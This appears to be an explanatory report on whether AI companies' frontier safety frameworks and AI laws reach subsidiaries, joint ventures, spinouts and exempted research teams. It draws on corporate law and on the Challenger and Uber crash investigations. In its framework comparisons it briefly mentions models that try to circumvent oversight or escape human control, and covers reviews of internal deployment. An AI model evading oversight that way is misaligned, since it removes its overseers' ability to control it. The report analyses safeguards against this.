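# Whether AI safety policies and laws reach subsidiaries, joint ventures, spinouts and semi-independent research teams

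## What it means for a safety policy to cover part of a company

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Many leading developers publish one, and some laws now require it. Each policy binds the organization it calls "we", and each law binds a particular type of company. But a powerful model may come from a research team with unusual freedom, a subsidiary with its own directors, a joint venture with an outside partner, or a spinout that left with some of its old owner's staff and technology. Such a model might fall under the owner's safety rules, the unit's own, or none. Few cases in AI have been documented, so most of the evidence comes from the wording of policies and laws, and from industries that faced the same problem earlier.

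METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. A typical threshold is the ability to give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. The company tests its models for signs that they are near a threshold. If they are, it promises stronger safeguards before release and tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. Eight of the frameworks also set conditions for halting development.

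Some of these duties begin long before a model is released. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" threshold, whatever the plans for release, so it matters during training whether the framework binds the unit doing the training. California's frontier AI law raises the same issue. The law, as METR quotes it, requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for "the large frontier developer's frontier models". Whether that includes a model trained by a subsidiary depends on whether the model counts as the parent's.

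### Legal persons, ownership and control

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts, owe duties and be sued in its own name. A research team inside a company doesn't have this status, and the law treats its work as the company's. A subsidiary is a separate company that a parent company controls. The parent and its subsidiaries form a corporate group, which is generally not a legal person, so a duty has to apply to one or more of the companies in the group.

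*The Fallacy of Complete Corporate Separateness* (Pargendler 2024) distinguishes asset partitioning from regulatory partitioning. Asset partitioning keeps a company's property and debts separate from those of its shareholders. Regulatory partitioning does the same for other legal duties and characteristics, so it is the kind that matters for whether a safety duty on one member of a corporate group extends to another. *The Corporation as a Nexus for Regulation* (Pargendler 2020) gives the example of Alice, an entrepreneur who owns a few shares in Apple. If a criminal conviction bars Alice from government contracts, Apple can still sell to the government. If Alice controlled Apple, lawmakers and courts would sometimes extend the ban to the company.

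Pargendler argues that the degree of legal separation between a company and its owners is a policy choice, which lawmakers make differently from one field to another. US sanctions rules cover any company at least half owned by sanctioned persons. Antitrust law treats a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary as one person in conspiracy cases. The US Supreme Court took a narrower approach in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003). The statute in that case protected companies in which a foreign state held a majority of the shares, and the Court held that only direct ownership counted. The companies were not protected because Israel owned them through other companies.

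Pargendler criticises the majority's reasoning in that case because it treated looking behind a company to its owners as a rare remedy for fraud. She argues that courts and legislatures do this routinely for ordinary policy reasons. Her examples support the claim that it is common, but about half of them are statutes, treaties or regulations that explicitly state the connection. If a safety law doesn't mention subsidiaries, whether it covers them depends on a judge's view of the law's purpose. If the policy is a voluntary framework, the company normally interprets it itself.

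Ownership and control of a company do not always go together. American securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, by contract or in some other way. A majority of the votes is clearly enough, but it is harder to decide whether a smaller holding gives control. Laster (2026), in *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, traces more than a century of attempts to do so. In 1912 the Supreme Court found that the Union Pacific railroad controlled another company through a stake of 37.5%, which later rose to 46%. The justices also considered that Union Pacific had bought the shares to get control, and that its president had gone on to run the other company. Twenty years later the scholars Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means put the practical minimum for control at about 15% for a shareholder without management's support, and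 noted that control might conceivably exist with no shares at all.

Many American statutes now presume control at 20% or 25% of the votes. A holder with fewer votes may still have control through a contract or a powerful position. Laster, a judge on Delaware's main business court, thinks this practical approach is the American consensus. But some Delaware decisions treated 35% as a floor in practice and gave little weight to influence other than votes, and a recent amendment to the state's corporation statute defines a controlling stockholder in similarly formal terms. The same minority stake can therefore count as control under one law but not another.

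Laws often use the word "affiliate" to cover related companies. Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or if the same person controls both, and control through intermediaries counts. This definition is broader than the ownership test in the Dole case.

A joint venture, a business that two or more otherwise separate companies own or run, can have two powerful owners and no single controller. Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 11 Joint Arrangements*, joint control exists only when the important decisions need the unanimous consent of the parties who share it, so each can block the others and none has control on its own. This is an accounting rule, and a safety law might define control differently. A spinout, a company formed from another company's staff, technology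 or business, also raises a question of timing. The original owner may keep a stake, and the researchers may continue the same work on the same model the day after the split, but for a different legal entity.

### Triggers

The scope of a policy or law is the set of organisations, models and activities it applies to. Within that scope, a duty usually applies only when a certain fact, called a trigger, is true.

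An entity trigger is a fact about the company, such as its revenue or spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the illustrative example of spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. California uses a revenue test, which a company meets if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*).

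A model trigger is a property of the model, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. American proposals have often used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ as its default for systemic risk.

With an activity trigger, the duty depends on what someone does with AI, such as training a model or using one to screen job applicants. For example, a bill that Texas legislators considered in 2025 would have required risk plans for AI decisions affecting people's access to jobs, banking and other services.

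A market-release trigger starts the duty when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. The duty might not apply while only the developer or its corporate group uses the model.

Laws can combine these triggers, and the choice of trigger affects how early anyone knows that a duty exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, while test results come only after development and figures on real-world impact only after release. A duty about how to train a model is therefore of little use if it depends on the number of customers, which is known only after the model is released. The report also warns about triggers that outsiders cannot check, because a rule may have little effect if a company alone decides whether it applies. It cites earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

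Ball and Ramakrishnan list several cases in which it is unclear how to count compute, despite its reputation as the objective measure. These include whether to count operations used in a failed training run that the developer restarted, or to generate artificial training data, and what to do if one model discovers the design for the next. Counting is harder when one company trains a model and another continues the training, because somebody must also decide whether to add the two companies' operations together.

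### Three kinds of coverage gap

A coverage gap is a risky activity that falls within a policy's purpose but that the policy does not cover, either as written or in practice. These gaps arise in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

*The duty binds a different legal person.* If a parent's published framework uses "we" to mean only the parent, and a subsidiary then trains a dangerous model, neither company has broken a promise. The parent made none about the subsidiary's models, and the subsidiary made none at all. This is true whatever the model's capabilities, so the fix is to change the definition of who must comply.

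*The trigger is not met.* The law covers the right company, but the fact that would start the duty is missing. The company's revenue may be too low, or it may use the model only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed federal law that defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Its ban on non-compliant deployment would therefore not apply to a model that the developer kept for itself, however capable, though the developer would still have to give the government information on request.

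Rules that apply only to models above a compute threshold can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. They take this as a reason to regulate companies instead of models. A company-level trigger would have avoided that problem, but it would matter more which entities count as part of the company.

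*The policy covers the unit on paper, but no one reviews it.* The wording includes the unit and the trigger has occurred, but nobody with the authority to test the model or stop the work looks at it. The safety staff may not know the project exists, or may lack access to its systems. A public authority can have the same problem. Kwon and Casper observe that officials could demand code and model weights under the proposed federal law, but would first have to know which company to ask. A model in internal use produces no customer complaints or outside research to alert them.

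It is hard to say how often units are neglected. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited, and no standardised external audits exist. Outsiders therefore have few ways to find a neglected unit, though this is not evidence that neglected units are common.

One unit can fall into more than one gap. A subsidiary might be outside its parent's framework and also earn too little for a law to apply to it directly. Defining "we" in the parent's framework to include the whole group would bring the subsidiary under the framework, but would achieve little if the parent's safety staff never visited the subsidiary.

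### Avoidance, reorganisation and neglect

Companies have long used separate legal persons to avoid duties. In a 1905 case described by Pargendler, the defendants had formed a corporation to hide rebates that broke the rules on rate discrimination. The court called the argument that the corporation was a separate legal person "neither new, nor deserving of new success". In a 1962 English case, a man agreed to sell a property, then transferred it to a new company he owned so that no court could force the sale. The judge called the company "a device and a sham".

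Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a hypothetical AI developer that splits its research spending among several companies so that none crosses the threshold. They expect the law to handle this because banking regulators already apply tests of common control, labour law can treat connected firms as one enterprise, and so few companies work at the frontier that a bad-faith attempt would stand out. A legislature worried about such splitting can add an anti-avoidance clause, which disregards corporate arrangements made to escape a duty.

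Such a clause depends on motive, and many gaps could open without any intent to evade the policy. Companies set up subsidiaries for tax reasons, to limit liability, to bring in investors or to hire abroad. A reorganisation can move a research team to another legal entity while the safety policy keeps its old definition of "we". Even without a reorganisation, Kwon and Casper describe how a company might gradually come to rely on an experimental model internally, with no single moment that anyone would call deployment. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reassurance that evasion would be obvious does not apply to these cases, because nobody is evading anything. The model is just as dangerous whatever the company intended, so a check on scope has to work even when everyone acted in good faith.

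### A fictional corporate group

A hypothetical corporate group makes the differences easier to see. The parent company, P, has annual revenue of $20 billion and has spent $12 billion on AI development over three years. Four units with some connection to P work on powerful models.

| Unit | Connection to P | Model | Unit's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team T | A team inside P | Unreleased; T trains it with 2×10²⁶ operations | None separate from P's |
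| Subsidiary S | P owns all of it, directly | S trains it with 2×10²⁶ operations | $5 million |
| Joint venture J | P and an outside company each own half | J trains it with 2×10²⁶ operations | $5 million |
| Spinout X | P owns 19% | X starts from a P model trained with 9×10²⁵ operations and trains it for another 3×10²⁵ | $5 million |

T, S and J each train a model of the same size. Training X's model took 1.2×10²⁶ operations in total, three quarters of them before X began its own training.

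## Which units companies' own safety frameworks cover

A company writes its own frontier safety framework, so it also decides which entities "we" refers to. Some companies name a legal entity, while others use a brand name that could mean one company or a whole corporate group.

Four frameworks from the spring and summer of 2026 show the range of coverage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) followed on 28 May. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from xAI, which develops the Grok models, took effect on 30 June, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 8 July. In the table, "not stated" means only that the framework doesn't mention a unit. The company may still review it.

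| Framework | Who "we" is | Subsidiaries or affiliates | Models that trigger assessment | Internal use | Who can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | "Google" | Not stated | General-purpose models close to or beyond Google's other models, before first external release | High-risk uses only, and only for some risks | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
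| OpenAI, 28 May 2026 | "OpenAI" | Two named companies; no rule for others | Models that meet the Californian or EU legal definition | "In some cases" | Not stated |
| xAI, 30 June 2026 | xAI LLC | Not stated | xAI's "frontier AI models", with no threshold | Yes, development and use | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | "Anthropic" | Not stated | All publicly deployed models, and internal models with significantly greater risks of certain kinds | Yes, for those internal models | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

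### Named companies and unnamed ones

OpenAI is the most specific of the four about which legal entities are responsible. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they meet the AI Act. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI also promises to present material changes to the framework to those directors and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

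A regulator can tell from this which company to write to. If a third company in the group trained a model, it is less clear whether the framework would apply. OpenAI has no clause extending the framework to every company it controls, so coverage would depend on whether the new company's model was one of "our" models. The Irish directors oversee risk, but OpenAI does not give them a stated power to halt training at another company in the group.

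Anthropic's policy refers to "Anthropic's models and actions" and lists no companies. It does require the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. A joint venture normally starts with a contract, so this officer might see the plan before anyone trained a model. The review alone would not commit the partner to anything, so Anthropic would have to write the safety duties into the contract.

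The same officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so would presumably decide whether a subsidiary's model counted as Anthropic's.

Anthropic has dealt with unclear wording in its safety policy before. After a year under its first policy, the company itself reported a small number of shortfalls, which it judged to pose minimal risk. It had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had also replaced a test named in the policy, although the wording left unclear whether that required a formal amendment. The next version extended the interval to six months and removed the ambiguity. None of the shortfalls involved a unit outside the policy, but Anthropic could handle a dispute about scope the same way, by interpreting its own text and then rewriting it.

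Outsiders can track changes to the frameworks' text. Anthropic published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, and it promises to publish each version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. OpenAI promises to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. A careful reader could therefore notice if either company narrowed its definition of "we", but a reorganisation that left the wording unchanged would be harder to spot.

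### Two frameworks at one company

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary framework and a second document written for legal compliance. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary and would describe what it considered best practice, even where that differed from the law. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and EU law, and says its older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

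OpenAI applies the Frontier Governance Framework to models that meet the legal definitions, which rely partly on training compute, while the Preparedness Framework does not depend on those compute thresholds. A small but capable model like o1-mini could therefore need a review under the Preparedness Framework but not under the Frontier Governance Framework.

The same could happen to a subsidiary. Its parent might include it in the voluntary policy but leave it out of the document that the law requires, so someone checking whether a unit is covered has to read both.

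### Google and its sister companies

Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, which also owns Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind's research. Isomorphic is a separate company, and Google is not its parent.

Google DeepMind mentions neither Alphabet nor Isomorphic in its framework's scope section or glossary. In the glossary, it defines an internal deployment as a release restricted to "Google employees" and an external deployment as a release to "entities outside of Google". Whether Isomorphic is outside depends on how broadly one reads "Google", and the two readings lead to quite different duties.

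Google promises to test a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment. If "Google" means only the company of that name, Isomorphic's scientists are outsiders, and making them the first outside users of a new model would require the test, while keeping the model at Google would not. However, Google may skip the test for small, private releases to particular organisations if the appropriate governance function decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. Giving a sister company access could easily count as such a release.

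If "Google" means all of Alphabet, Isomorphic's scientists count as insiders. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, so the framework would not require them for Isomorphic's use, even if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Google would still have to judge that the security around the model's weights was adequate. The broader reading of "we" therefore requires fewer safeguards when one part of the group shares a model with another.

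On the narrow reading, a model that Isomorphic trained itself is not Google's. On the broad reading, it still has to meet the definition of a frontier model, which requires "significant generality", the ability to do a wide range of tasks, and general abilities close to or above those of other Google models. A system that only predicts how molecules bind to each other would probably not meet that definition. To cover such a system, Google would have to change the definition as well as replace "Google" with "Alphabet" throughout the framework.

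Isomorphic's models may still undergo review. Google DeepMind describes the framework as one part of a wider set of responsibility and safety practices at Google, and Alphabet or Isomorphic may have their own rules. A model card from Isomorphic that described safety tests and the policy behind them would be much better evidence than the noun used in the glossary.

### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February 2026. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) covered two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* replaced it on 31 December 2025. The June 2026 version, which appeared after the takeover, covers four risk domains: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It uses some terms from the EU's code of practice and no longer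 refers to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for standards and best practices.

xAI's revised framework, from June, defines xAI as xAI LLC and does not mention SpaceX, the company's new owner. xAI's promises about Grok remained in place after the takeover, but SpaceX made none of its own in that document. If SpaceX moved Grok's developers and their computers to another of its companies, the framework would not clearly cover them unless that company adopted it.

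The acquisition could also affect whether a finished model is re-evaluated. xAI commits to a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and lists events that may prompt smaller evaluations in between. One is a change in the model's use or its integration into "xAI's systems" that materially increases risk. If SpaceX connected a Grok model to the software that runs its satellites, the systems would belong to SpaceX, so this trigger might not apply. A wider one might, since xAI may also re-evaluate a model if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk have materially changed. It also takes reports from firms that modify its models or build on them. But someone at xAI would have to learn what SpaceX had done, and even then the framework's wording is that xAI "may" run the evaluation, so it would not have to.

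The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade. The drop came after the takeover, but the index grades a company's safety work in general, so it does not show whether the takeover caused the drop.

### The same wording in the fictional group

Suppose the fictional company P had copied the wording of each of these frameworks in turn. Small differences in wording would change which of P's units were covered.

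If P's framework said only "P", it would be unclear whether it covered S, a subsidiary that P wholly owns. P could reasonably say that it did, because people often call a subsidiary's product the parent's, or that it didn't, because S is a separate company with its own directors. If P instead followed xAI and defined "we" as P LLC, it would be much harder to argue that S was included. OpenAI's approach would help only if P added S to its list of responsible companies.

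Joint venture J is a harder case, because P owns only half of it and the other owner may have a different framework or none. Each owner could believe that the other is handling the safety tests. None of the four frameworks has a rule for deciding whether a half-owned company's model is "ours".

Spinout X starts from a model that P trained and then trains it further. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run. P performed three quarters of the operations used to train X's model, so under Google's rule it is probably still a version of P's model. Unless P used the exception for small private releases, it would also have to assess the model before handing it over, because giving it to an outside organisation would be an external deployment.

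After the handover, P's duties become much weaker. Google promises further checks when it releases a later version of its own model. If P had made the same promise, that promise would not clearly apply to a version that X trained and released. X could add a dangerous capability in the last quarter of the training, and P's original assessment would not cover it. X would need its own framework, or P would need to make continued testing a condition of the transfer.

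### Models that stay inside the company

Team T has the simplest legal position of P's four units because it is part of P. But its model is unreleased, and the four frameworks treat unreleased models differently.

Google's requirements depend on the type of risk. It manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", but the full test of dangerous capabilities is due before the first external deployment. Google requires safeguards against misuse only as a condition of external deployment. For risks from automated AI research and from models that might undermine human control, it also reviews what it calls high-risk internal deployments. Its examples are using a model to automate AI research or to build internal security infrastructure. Under Google's wording, T would need that review if its model had reached one of the relevant capability levels and T let it run experiments to improve the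 next model, but not if T used it for ordinary office work.

The corporate boundary matters again here, because one of those levels is the ability to fully automate, at roughly comparable cost, the work of any team "at Google" trying to improve AI capabilities. Google may also use its own progress in speeding up research to judge how close it is to these levels. If the fastest automation happened at a sister company, Google's own research teams might show little sign of it.

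Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that it has found to pose significantly greater risks of automated research or high-stakes misalignment, meaning harmful action by a model in a sensitive position. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model goes well beyond everything Anthropic has analysed publicly, the company promises an analysis within 30 days of concluding this. The public may therefore learn about the model only after Anthropic has begun to use it.

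Anthropic is unusual in making its practice visible. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on how the report covers unreleased models and on the review before internal deployment, and a long appendix describes how the company monitors internal use. This is fairly good evidence that the policy reaches models customers have never seen, but it is not evidence about models at a separate company, since the report concerns Anthropic's own.

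OpenAI's wording is narrower. OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has deployed externally, and in some cases internally, for risks that result from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". That wording covers a model that tries to escape human control, but does not clearly cover an employee who uses an unreleased model to plan a biological attack. It also leaves open which cases count as "some cases". The Preparedness Framework's safeguards during development partly make up for these gaps.

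xAI makes the broadest written promise. It will go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. T's model would need that finding even if P never sold it to anyone. xAI says its evaluations come before "wider deployment", but it does not say how early in training the first one must happen.

### Who can say no

Of the four companies, Anthropic is the clearest about who can stop a project. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what should happen to the development or deployment plans that depend on it. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, after approving a risk report, but both bodies must approve it if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

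That chain of authority fits a team inside Anthropic. A subsidiary would have its own directors and managers, and the Responsible Scaling Officer might hold no position there. Anthropic could still use its power as owner to make the subsidiary stop, but someone would first have to tell the officer about the problem. Anthropic lets its staff report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to an executive who does not answer to the officer, but "Anthropic staff" might not include a subsidiary's employees.

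Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all critical AI-development activities and to use AI to search them for signs of trouble. Such records could help the safety staff find a project nobody had told them about, if it ran on systems the records covered. A joint venture that rented its own computers might not appear in them.

The other three companies are vaguer about who decides. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the update, calls the framework's one-paragraph governance section thin. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't name the person who makes the final decision and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details. xAI assigns "risk owners" and says it may temporarily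 shut down a system that is making harm more likely, but it names no person or committee with the power to stop a training run.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from a proposal by Campos and colleagues that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They explained each score, quoted the passages that supported it and suggested an improvement. They then weighted the criteria to get an overall percentage.

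The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, using only commitments that at least one developer had already made.

Risk governance, the part of the study most relevant to who can block a decision, had the widest gap between the median score, which was 20%, and the best practices combined, which would have scored 75%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The study also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto.

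These percentages do not measure how well a framework covers a corporate group. The study divides its results into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Governance covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. None of these headings concerns which companies in a group a framework binds. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a documented commitment may not match what a company does, and that their scoring involves judgement. They scored the frameworks of 2025, so Anthropic's 34% does not describe the policy it rewrote in February 2026.

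### New teams at Meta and Microsoft

Meta and Microsoft are both among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR lists, and each has set up a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If such a team is part of the company, the company's promises already apply to it, even if it has a famous leader and its own name, and the framework doesn't have to mention it. If either company moved its team into a subsidiary, it would become uncertain whether those promises still applied, as it is for S.

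It matters more whether someone outside these teams reviews their work and can overrule their leader. The 2025 scores are only limited evidence of this. Microsoft got 25% on the criterion for an executive risk officer because its framework mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. Stelling and colleagues credited four companies with at least a partial version of the role, and Meta was not one of them. Meta's overall standing has since improved, with the Future of Life Institute moving it from sixth place to fourth in July 2026, but a company-wide grade can rise while one team's practices change little. Model cards from the new teams would be more useful, particularly if they showed who tested each model, under which version of the framework, and who approved its release.

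## Research teams exempted from ordinary company process

A skunkworks is a small team inside a company that management frees from many ordinary procedures. The name comes from the aircraft maker Lockheed, whose engineers used it for a secret design shop during the Second World War. The company's safety framework covers such a team, but the team can still escape review, often without anyone deciding that it should. This happens because safety staff mostly learn about new projects through the ordinary procedures that management has waived.

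Suppose the chief executive of the fictional company P wants Team T, a unit inside P, to try a new training method quickly.

T's leader used to report to the head of research, who met the head of safety every week. The first change is that T's leader now reports to the chief executive, who has little time to ask about details. To prevent leaks, P also restricts T's code, messages and test results to team members. Nobody thinks to add the safety staff to the access list, and they could ask for access only if they knew there was something to ask about.

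Then the chief executive waives some approvals. P normally requires a signature before a large training run, and another before a model gets access to the internet or to company systems. Some of these approvals are just paperwork, but one of the forms was how the safety staff found out that a new model existed.

T also gets its own compute budget, so it no longer has to explain its plans to the people who allocate P's chips. A run of 2×10²⁶ operations is hard to hide completely. If each chip performed 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100, the run would occupy 50,000 chips for almost four months. The data-centre staff would certainly notice, but they would see only that a team was using chips it was entitled to use, not what the model can do.

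That leaves the review before a product launch, and T has no product. Its model could spend months writing P's code and running experiments with access to P's systems before a launch review, which may never happen. If P's framework requires tests during development, P is now breaking it, possibly without knowing. Any one of the earlier procedures might have prevented this, so it matters which ones a company waives.

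### What Lockheed's rules dropped and kept

Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, who founded Lockheed's Skunk Works, wrote 14 rules for running it. According to Libarynth's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works*, they grew out of the XP-80 jet fighter project in 1943, and Johnson formalised them in the early 1950s. Lockheed's successor, Lockheed Martin, says in *The Skunk Works® Legacy* that the rules are still in use.

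Several of Johnson's rules match what happened to T. The manager gets "practically complete control" of the program and reports to a division president or higher. The team should have 10% to 25% as many people as a normal project, and the company should restrict the number of people with any connection to the project "in an almost vicious manner". redasadki.me's *Skunk Works* (2015) reproduces the last four rules from the memoir of Johnson's successor, Ben Rich. These include timely funding and strict control of outsiders' access.

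But Johnson kept more controls than the word "skunkworks" suggests. His rules require few reports but a thorough record of important work. They also require a monthly review of both the money spent and the projected cost of finishing the program. Johnson wanted less duplicated inspection, but the Air Force and the Navy had approved the inspection system that remained. The team also had to flight-test its own aircraft, starting early.

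The tenth rule is the most useful one for AI companies. Under it, the team and its customer should agree on the specifications well before signing a contract. The rule also recommends a section listing which important military requirements the team will knowingly not meet, and why. The team still gets its exemptions, but the customer can object to them before signing.

T also differs from the Skunk Works because its customer is P itself, whereas the Skunk Works had the military as a customer. Johnson's second rule required the military to have its own small project office, and his twelfth called for close daily contact between that office and the contractor. The office's staff were outsiders with security clearance, technical knowledge and control of the money. If P copied the rules on control and secrecy but gave no one the military's role, T would have the freedom of the Skunk Works without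 its main outside check.

Johnson's rules show that a famously independent team could work quickly under some outside supervision. They are his idea of good management, though, and don't prove that the checks caught dangerous mistakes. The essay *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* quotes his complaint that other organisations had very seldom followed the formula.

### Structural secrecy

Information about a risk can fail to reach the people who need it even when nobody has restricted access. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "structural secrecy" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape.

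The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued on a conference call that it was too dangerous to fly at such a low temperature. NASA managers on the call challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. The senior NASA officials who gave final permission to launch never heard about the argument.

Vaughan used "structural secrecy" for the way several features of an organisation combine to make it harder for people to know what is going on and interpret it correctly, even without a cover-up. The organisation divides its work among specialists, who may not understand one another's technical language. Reports become shorter as they move up the hierarchy, and doubts tend to disappear from the summaries. People receive more documents than they can read. Safety staff may also depend on information from the engineers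 they are supposed to check, as they did at NASA.

An AI company could lose information in the same way. For example, a researcher might notice that a model behaves strangely in one test and mention it in a long internal document. The executives might then receive a summary that correctly places the model below every capability threshold but omits the strange behaviour.

The concept is hard to test, because after almost any accident an investigator can find someone who knew about the problem and someone else who didn't. NASA's case is still a useful warning, because the information got lost even though each shuttle flight went through several levels of formal review. A team like T has the same difficulties, and its access list also keeps the safety staff out.

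### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group developed the company's self-driving cars. In March 2018 it was a division of Uber with its own leaders and engineers, unlike Cruise, which General Motors ran as a separate subsidiary.

On the night of 18 March, one of ATG's test cars, a modified Volvo, was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

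The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found from the car's data that the driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. With each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not determine that she was crossing in front of the car. ATG had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

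With 1.2 seconds left, the system calculated that a collision was imminent. ATG had programmed it to wait one second at this point so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The operator had been looking at a mobile phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which ATG switched off whenever its own system was driving because the two could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with that braking turned on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

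In its 2019 report, the safety board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed ATG for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture, and criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of the tests.

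The details behind those findings mostly concern ATG's management. A few months earlier, ATG had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. ATG had no dedicated safety manager and no safety management system, meaning a set of routines for finding hazards, assigning each one to someone and checking that the fix works.

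ATG added the one-second delay to prevent needless braking and switched off Volvo's system to prevent interference. Together, these choices left the car relying on the operator to brake in an emergency. With only one operator on board, nobody else was there to notice that the operator had looked away. A safety manager would have been responsible for considering these decisions together.

Lost information does not explain everything, because one warning did reach people with the power to act, though they had little time. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager at ATG, emailed its leaders to warn that the cars were often in accidents and that some operators were doing their jobs badly. The technology news site The Information reported on the email that December.

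After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads. When it resumed in Pittsburgh that December, it put two operators in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second delay, improved the software's handling of pedestrians outside crosswalks and began monitoring operators in real time. ATG began building a safety management system, which the board urged it to finish. Few of these changes needed new technology, so a reviewer with enough authority could have asked for most of them before the fatal crash.

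ATG lacked an adequate safety process of its own, and nobody elsewhere in Uber made up for it. The safety board did not find that Uber had exempted ATG from a process the rest of the company followed. The case is therefore good evidence that a specialised unit can go without proper review inside a single company, but weaker evidence about deliberate exemptions. A corporate boundary played no part in the crash, because ATG became a separate company only afterwards, in 2019, when Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $1 billion in it.

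### AI models used inside the company

There is no publicly documented case of an AI company exempting a team from its safety framework and that team's model then causing serious harm. There is better evidence about what can go wrong when a company uses its own models internally, including unreleased ones.

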